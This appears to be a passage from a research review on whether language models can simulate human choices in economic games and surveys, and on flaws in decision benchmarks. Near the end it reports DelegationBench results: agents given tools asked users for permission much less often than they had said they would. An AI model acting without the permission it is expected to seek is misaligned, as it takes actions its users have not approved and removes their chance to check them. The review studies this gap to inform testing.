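Saxena and colleagues warn that contamination is likely because the human data was published before the models were trained. They point out that training on the data does not guarantee that a model will behave like people, but still call for tests on unpublished experiments and in more cultures. The survey and the job experiment both took place in the United States.

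Decision models are, however, cheaper and faster to run. The researchers estimate that simulating 10,000 people making 50 decisions each would cost $3–9 and take 4.5 to 13.5 hours with Perplexity's model, compared with roughly $400–600 and one to four days with GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon.

### Matching the average in 121 games

A model can also match people's average choice in many situations without reproducing how individuals differ. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with more than 500 people who had played one-shot games at a festival in Barcelona.

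Each player chose to cooperate or defect. The payoff was always 10 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator ranged from 5 to 15, and for cooperating against a defector from 0 to 10, which made 121 games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model played every game 20 times.

The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference between people's cooperation rate and the predicted rate in each game.

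| | Average cooperation | Typical error | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 18 points | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 25 points | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 30 points | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 31 points | 0.78 |

The equilibrium was closest to people's overall average, but Llama was much better at predicting which games people would cooperate in. Qwen's choices were closer to the equilibrium than to people's. An error of 18 points is still large for a model that the study describes as reproducing human patterns "with high fidelity". Part of that error is chance, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of a cooperation rate.

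The original experimenters had sorted the players into types:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | Cooperating can't leave them behind the other player |
| Pessimist | 21% | Cooperating has the better worst case |
| Optimist | 20% | Mutual cooperation pays more than defecting against a cooperator |
| Trustful | 17% | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | At random |

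In a prisoner's dilemma, only the trustful players and about half of the undefined ones cooperate, or 23% of people. A model that cooperates in 23% of its runs would match the average in every game but could still misrepresent how individuals behave across games. Over five such games, about 17% of people would cooperate every time, because the trustful players always do. If the model's runs are independent, only 0.06% of its simulated players would (0.23⁵).

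Cera Palatsi and colleagues, who were not trying to simulate individuals, count it as an advantage that Llama matched the overall pattern without descriptions of particular people. But the match depended heavily on how they collected the answers. When Llama answered with only a label, its choices looked almost random. The human-like pattern appeared clearly only after the researchers had Llama reason in steps and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty arithmetic or logic. People also make such mistakes, so the filter removes a kind of variation that exists among people.

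The researchers also had Llama play 320 new games and registered a plan for testing its predictions on people. Testing them would be stronger evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit people's answers.

Other open models have done worse on a related task. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people over 100 rounds and found that every model's cooperation rate differed from people's. In one of its two conditions, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80%.

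### Giving the model more context

Some mismatches arise because a model answers a different question from the one the researcher meant. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a shopper would buy a bottle of wine at $10, and then at $30. In an experiment with people, the bottle is the same and only the price changes. The model may answer as if the $30 bottle were better wine, so its answers would understate how much a higher price puts buyers off.

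Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) distinguish two ways to help a model in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*. *Context formation* explains the experiment's design, for instance that the price was set at random. *Context navigation* guides the model's reasoning about what to do. They tested both on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, using three earlier experiments with people.

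Explaining the design was enough to make the models behave like people in a simple task about how demand changes with price. They needed both kinds of help in a purchasing game and a crowdfunding game, where players had to draw conclusions from what others did. For example, someone who sees a long queue outside a restaurant may conclude that the food is good, but only if the people in the queue know something about it.

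Models with stronger reasoning needed less guidance on how to reason, but they still needed a clear description of the experiment. A model that reasons well but misunderstands the experiment can give a wrong answer confidently and consistently. Researchers who already know what people did may also write guidance that leads the model to the same choices, and they will then learn little from the simulation about a new experiment.

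### Training on human choices

Another approach is to train a model on records of what people did. The best-known example is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025). Binz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text.

Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a familiar task, or tested it on a kind of task that was not in the training data.

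Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accept that Centaur predicts people's choices well, but found that its behaviour differs systematically from theirs when it makes the choices itself. Predicting someone's 31st choice is easier after seeing their first 30, which show whether the person is cautious or quick to switch. When the model simulates a participant, it has no real choices to follow, so it has to generate the differences between people itself, and its early mistakes affect its later choices.

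Another objection is that Centaur predicts human choices without working like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. This difference matters less to an economist who only needs accurate predictions, unless the model is applied to a new situation where memory limits affect what people do.

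Other projects have improved predictions by using human data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. On studies not in the training data, their best model matched the spread of human answers more closely than the model they started from. The reported improvement is 26% or 36%, depending on the version of the paper.

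In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) used human data from a few "seed" games to build simulated players, then used these players to predict how people would start playing 1,500 new but related games. The simulated players predicted people's choices more accurately than unmodified models, equilibrium predictions, and a theory in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The researchers registered these experiments in advance, which makes this some of the strongest evidence that training on human choices can carry over to new situations. However, the new games were still related to the seed games, and Kong and colleagues caution that such methods can fail when the new task is too different from the training tasks.

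### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists often want to know what changes people's answers, such as which of several messages makes people more willing to get vaccinated. A model could predict this without matching the spread of opinion, because the result depends only on differences between average responses.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 people in the United States. They had the model answer as various Americans who had seen different messages, and the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, with predictions at least as good as those of human forecasters.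 Predictions were also accurate for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results.

However, the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose three messages raise willingness to get vaccinated by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but every predicted effect is double the real one. A researcher who used these predictions to choose a sample size would recruit only about a quarter of the people needed, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

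GPT-4 was also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican respondents. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

Other tests of GPT-4 from 2024 had similar results. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the 618 main effects in 154 psychology experiments. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models and 119 experts to forecast the results of one large study. The forecasts' correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

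### Averages, spread or replacement

The evidence best supports using models to predict averages, particularly to rank messages or policies by their likely effects. A health agency with 50 possible messages could use a model to choose ten to test on people. It should not rely on the predicted size of the effects or assume that the method works equally well outside American surveys.

Predicting the spread of choices is more promising than it was before decision models appeared, but the predictions need checking against human data each time. In the games, it was hard to beat a prediction that choices would split evenly. A model can also get the overall spread right while being wrong about who chooses what. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between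 demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people support a policy, and a model puts the figures at 75% and 25%. If the groups are equally large, the model's national figure of 50% is correct, but a campaign that relied on the model would badly misjudge both groups.

Models are not ready to replace human participants in behavioral research. A "digital twin" is a model set up to answer as one particular person. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that these twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitate.

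Better predictions would not remove every objection. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasting from measurement. A forecaster can predict an election without interviewing voters, and the ballot count will show whether the prediction was right. But a government that wants to know what people think of a new tax today has to ask some of them, because there is no later count to check a model against.

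## When do benchmark scores mean what they seem to mean?

A model's score on a decision-making benchmark depends partly on the software that records its answers, the layout of the questions, the model's training data, and the people it is compared with. Readers can mistake a problem with any of these for a trait of the model.

### Empty answers that became moves

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their own benchmark of 1,855 games between seven models against the raw transcripts and withdrew several of its main findings. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Some reasoning models often used up the limit before answering and returned nothing. The software then filled in a fixed move and recorded it as the model's choice.

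| Game | Move the software filled in | Share of Kimi K2's answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Bluffing game** | Claim 1, and challenge claims of 5 or more | 99.5% |
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | Defect | 78% |
| **Auction** | The equilibrium bid | 88.8% |

These moves made Kimi K2 look like a skilled player. It defected whenever it failed to answer, which scored well against partners that kept cooperating. The first release of the study praised its timing. In the auction, it seemed to bid perfectly. The other models' ratings were wrong too, because they gained points in the bluffing game by beating opponents that were not choosing their own moves.

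The bluffing game also had the wrong target. Each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides how high a claim to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. Challenging a bluff earns 4 points, and challenging an honest claim loses 2.

In the equilibrium that the researchers calculated, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. One-third of all claims of 6 are then bluffs, so challenging one earns nothing on average:

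1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0

The benchmark measured bluffing only when a player held a 1, 2 or 3. In equilibrium, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do, so the target rate should have been 2/3. The first release used a target of 0.340, calculated from different payoffs than the ones the models played for, and reported that the models converged on it. The recorded rate drifted down to 0.344, but largely because the moves filled in for the models never bluffed. In the models' own answers, the rate stayed between 0.48 and 0.64.

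A third error reversed a finding about wording. The first release reported that two plainer descriptions of the game stopped the models from bluffing at all. In fact, the analysis software had looked for data that these versions had not saved, and had reported the missing data as zero. The corrected rates are:

| | Original description | Formal description | Minimal description |
|---|---|---|---|
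| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

The plainer descriptions made GPT-4o mini bluff far more but did not change how often Claude Haiku bluffed. The reason is unclear, because the new versions both dropped the word "bluff" and showed the range of allowed claims in every round, which the original did not. Each figure also comes from just ten games.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move only if it matches the model's raw answer, and drop a model from a game if fewer than half of its moves match. This is much better than inventing moves, but the scores could still mislead, because a model may run out of tokens mainly on difficult decisions, leaving mostly answers to easy ones. Raising the token limit and rerunning the games would be safer.

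### A rationality score that depends on the currency

The first release also treated the sensitivity parameter in the quantal response formula as a measure of strategic skill. (The study calls it λ, but it is the β of earlier sections.) Suppose a model picks the better of two options 73% of the time when that option pays $1 more. Its β is 1, because

1 / (1 + e^(−1 × 1)) = 0.73

If the researcher enters the payoffs in cents, the difference becomes 100. The same choices now give a β of 0.01, because

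1 / (1 + e^(−0.01 × 100)) = 0.73

The model's behaviour has not changed, but its measured "rationality" has fallen by 99%. Multiplying every payoff by *s* divides the fitted β by *s*, so estimates from games with different payoffs are not comparable. Multiplying β by the typical payoff gap between a player's best and worst options removes the units. In this example, the result is 1 in both currencies.

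Even then, users can make a model's answers less random by changing a setting, which can raise β without changing what the model prefers. The formula may also describe the model's choices badly. In the bluffing game, a rule that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium and noisy-choice formula that the researchers tried.

### Option order, labels and wording

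Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how answer order affects accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They put the correct answer under A in every question, then did the same with B, C and D. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| | English, immediate answer | English, step-by-step answer | Chinese, step-by-step answer |
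|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models were generally steadier, and asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unaffected when it reasoned at length before answering. But GPT-5.2's result in Chinese shows that a model can pass this check in one language and fail it in another.

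Moving an answer from A to B changes both its letter and its position, so this test can't show whether a model favours the letter A or whichever option comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in a similar test. Researchers disagree about which habit is stronger, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. It recommends changing the order of the options as the only workable remedy for commercial models that return only text.

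Averaging over the order of the options removes the overall tilt in a model's answers but can hide its cause. Suppose a model choosing between $50 and a gamble always picks the first option. If the $50 comes first in half the questions and the gamble comes first in the other half, the model takes each 50% of the time. It looks undecided about risk, though its choices don't depend on risk at all. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average.

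They can also estimate the habit directly. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a formula of this kind:

P(choose first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second + α))

A positive α means that the model tends to choose the first option, whatever it is. Several models had a large α, which the researchers removed before ranking the tasks. The correction assumes that this tendency is equally strong in every question.

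The best recent evidence on gambles comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 points and a sure amount between 5 and 15 points, and found the sure amount at which each model switched. They then varied details that should not matter. The table shows how many points the switching amount moved.

| | Order of the two options | All sure amounts together or one at a time | Answer format |
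|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewording the prompt in 37 ways changed Opus 5's score by 0.86 points, excluding the most extreme fifth of the results, and barely changed the other three models' scores. A larger change means less stability, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

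Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have become more consistent because they increasingly calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is presented. This would also explain why the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested.

Question format can matter much more when the answer can't be calculated. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked ten models whether an AI assistant should carry out an action, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. When the same 48 scenarios were presented in five equivalent formats, how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points, while the rate for GPT-OSS-20B varied by 52.5 points. A score from one format would therefore be a poor measure of how often GPT-OSS-20B chooses to act.

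### Has the model seen the problem before?

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for test questions. The usual filters look for identical text, such as 13 words in a row, so they would miss a story that poses the same problem in different words. For example, a model could learn the answer to this report's opening question about a firm from a story about a charity that has already spent $9 million on an unfinished hospital.

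In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such reworded copies in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and found the closest matches to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the question. They found copies of every question in one programming test and of 76% of the questions in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

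The researchers also trained models on reworded copies of half the questions in a reasoning test, mixed into other data at a realistic rate of about four in 10,000. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10–11 points. In their experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, so the models had improved more at the benchmark than at reasoning in general.

This limits how much fresh questions can help. Putting new numbers in an old template, as STEER-ME does, stops a model from reciting a remembered answer, but a model trained on the template still has an advantage. New rules, like those in the invented card games and unlabelled payoff tables described earlier, reduce that advantage more. Spiesberger and colleagues did not search for decision benchmarks, so their results do not show how contaminated those are.

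Most leading developers keep their training data private, so outside researchers can't search it for test problems. They can instead compare a model's answers to a famous problem with its answers to a disguised version. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) did this with five classic psychology experiments, varying whether the material was from the textbook or invented and whether the prompt named the experiment.

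In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. People go along with the group about 37% of the time. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120B did.

| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| **Textbook lines** | 0% | 83.3% |
| **Invented symbols** | 0% | 39.2% |

A researcher would conclude that this model conforms far more than people do if the prompt named the experiment, and that it never conforms if the prompt didn't. The model may have recalled the famous result or taken the name as an instruction to conform. Not all models show this effect, since two Llama models almost never conformed whether or not the experiment was named.

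Disguising a problem can also change the right answer. In Bose's anchoring test, irrelevant numbers had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities but an almost total effect on its estimates of invented ones. Nobody can know the price of an invented commodity, so it is reasonable to use the only number available. A good disguise changes the story but keeps the relevant information the same. Huang and colleagues instead deliberately changed the rules of the St. Petersburg game and tested whether the answers changed sensibly.

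*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that newer models recognise social experiments more often than older ones, so recognition may be a growing problem. It points out that people have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in some games.

### Who are the people in the comparison?

A human baseline from a small sample can be inaccurate. If 70% of 47 people take a sure $50, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for 360 people. A model that takes the $50 in 60% of its answers might match the population and still differ from the 47 people sampled.

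Even a large sample can be unrepresentative. Mei and colleagues had records of 88,595 players, but most were students. DelegationBench took its human answers from three computer-science students, who all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with them varied by up to 25 percentage points depending on which student's answers were used as the standard, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

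Careless answers are harder to detect. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) recruited 55 Americans online to complete a two-hour questionnaire about everyday dilemmas. They included five hidden attention checks, which told participants which option to pick, and excluded the eight people who failed more than two. They also repeated five dilemmas with the options in a new order, and the remaining 47 people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time.

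A model that predicted everyone's first answers perfectly would match only about 69% of their second answers, so that figure is a more useful ceiling than 100%. Few of the benchmarks in earlier sections report how often people give the same answer when asked again.

Online participants may also be using the models that researchers want to compare them with. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes some participants who get help from a model with their answers and others who have a model complete the whole study. Suppose 60% of people would take the $50, but a fifth of participants let a model answer for them and it always takes the $50. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%, which makes the model's choices look closer to people's choices than they are.

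Data from before chatbots avoids this problem but is more likely to be in the models' training data. New experiments in a supervised laboratory avoid both problems but cost more.

### Playing for nothing

Many experiments pay people according to their choices, while a model that "wins" $100 receives nothing. People tend to be more cautious when the stakes are high and real, so a difference between paid people and an unpaid model may come from the payment. The simplest remedy is to ask people the same hypothetical question. Huang, Qin and colleagues came close to this by paying attentive participants $20 whatever they chose.

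Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that their final points would decide how much extra computing power they or another AI received, or how strongly someone would steer its later answers towards being helpful. When the beneficiary was human, they said each point was worth $10. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react. Nobody handed over any computing power or money, so the results show how models respond to a description of stakes.

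Even without such rewards, choices depended on who the points were for. Kimi K3 switched to the sure option at 9.6 points when playing for itself and at 7.8 when playing for a person. A prompt that doesn't specify who gets the money therefore omits a detail that can change the answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's caution also depended on the amount at stake. It valued a gamble worth $10 on average at about $10, but one worth $10 million on average at about $9.2 million. Someone who tested it only with small sums would not have predicted its caution with large ones, even though its answers hardly changed when the wording did.

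Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made models do the task they chose, so each choice had a real consequence. The models were more likely to pick the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. This tests more than a stated preference, but the stake is work, and nobody can convert that into dollars to compare it with a paid gamble.

### Do test choices predict behaviour in use?

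Few studies compare a model's choices on a test with its behaviour in tasks that use tools, and none appears to do so for the gambles and economic games in this report. Mikaelson and colleagues say that choices between lotteries may not predict how agents behave, and leave the question to future research. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which examines when models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour, also does not test long tasks or real tools.

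The closest comparison is DelegationBench, in which the ten models first judged 48 proposed actions by choosing answers from a menu. Pochampally then gave them the same situations as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40.0% to 6.7%. Flash-Lite had also agreed with the human answers more than any other model, so a company that chose a model by that score would have got one that rarely asked the user when acting.

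Each model used the proposed tool more often in the situations where its menu answer was more often to act, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.75. But the menu answers did not predict which models would act most. Across the ten models, the correlation was −0.49, and it nearly disappeared without the two Gemini models.

The two tests differed in several ways. The menu mentioned permission and showed a proposed action, while the task did neither, so the study does not show why the models stopped asking. Its tasks were also short, and in longer tasks early mistakes can lead to more mistakes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason not to judge agents by single answers.

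Evidence on personality points the same way. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 recorded runs by agents built on 80 models and compared them with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. Models that described themselves as extraverted were hardly more "energetic" in their work. The correlation was 0.07, compared with about 0.30 for people. But the researchers measured energy partly by phrases such as "let me check", so the questionnaire and the energy measure may concern different things.

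Some of the gap appears even when models don't use tools. In Huang, Qin and colleagues' study, the values that models endorsed on a questionnaire correlated at 0.32 with the values behind their choices in dilemmas. The correlation for people was 0.41, so questionnaires predict people's choices weakly too. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" that also covers cases like GPT-4's failure to use its correct predictions in Battle of the Sexes.

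In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose scoring agent tests by how well they predict performance on other tasks. Researchers would rank agents on the test and on tasks outside it, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Shadarevian and colleagues have already done something similar with their card games, and found that the ranking of models largely held in other kinds of games. Nobody has yet shown that this ranking holds for agents that manage a budget or negotiate a contract for a real user.

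Until such evidence exists, a company can test the behaviour it needs in the setting where it will use the model. It can also leave less to the model's judgement by giving it written rules. When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules about when to ask, they made the right decision 97–100% of the time, and they made no errors on 17 decisions from a simulated shop with working tools. An assistant that must never delete a file without permission should have that rule in its instructions, and its owner should use real tools and disposable files to test whether it follows the rule.
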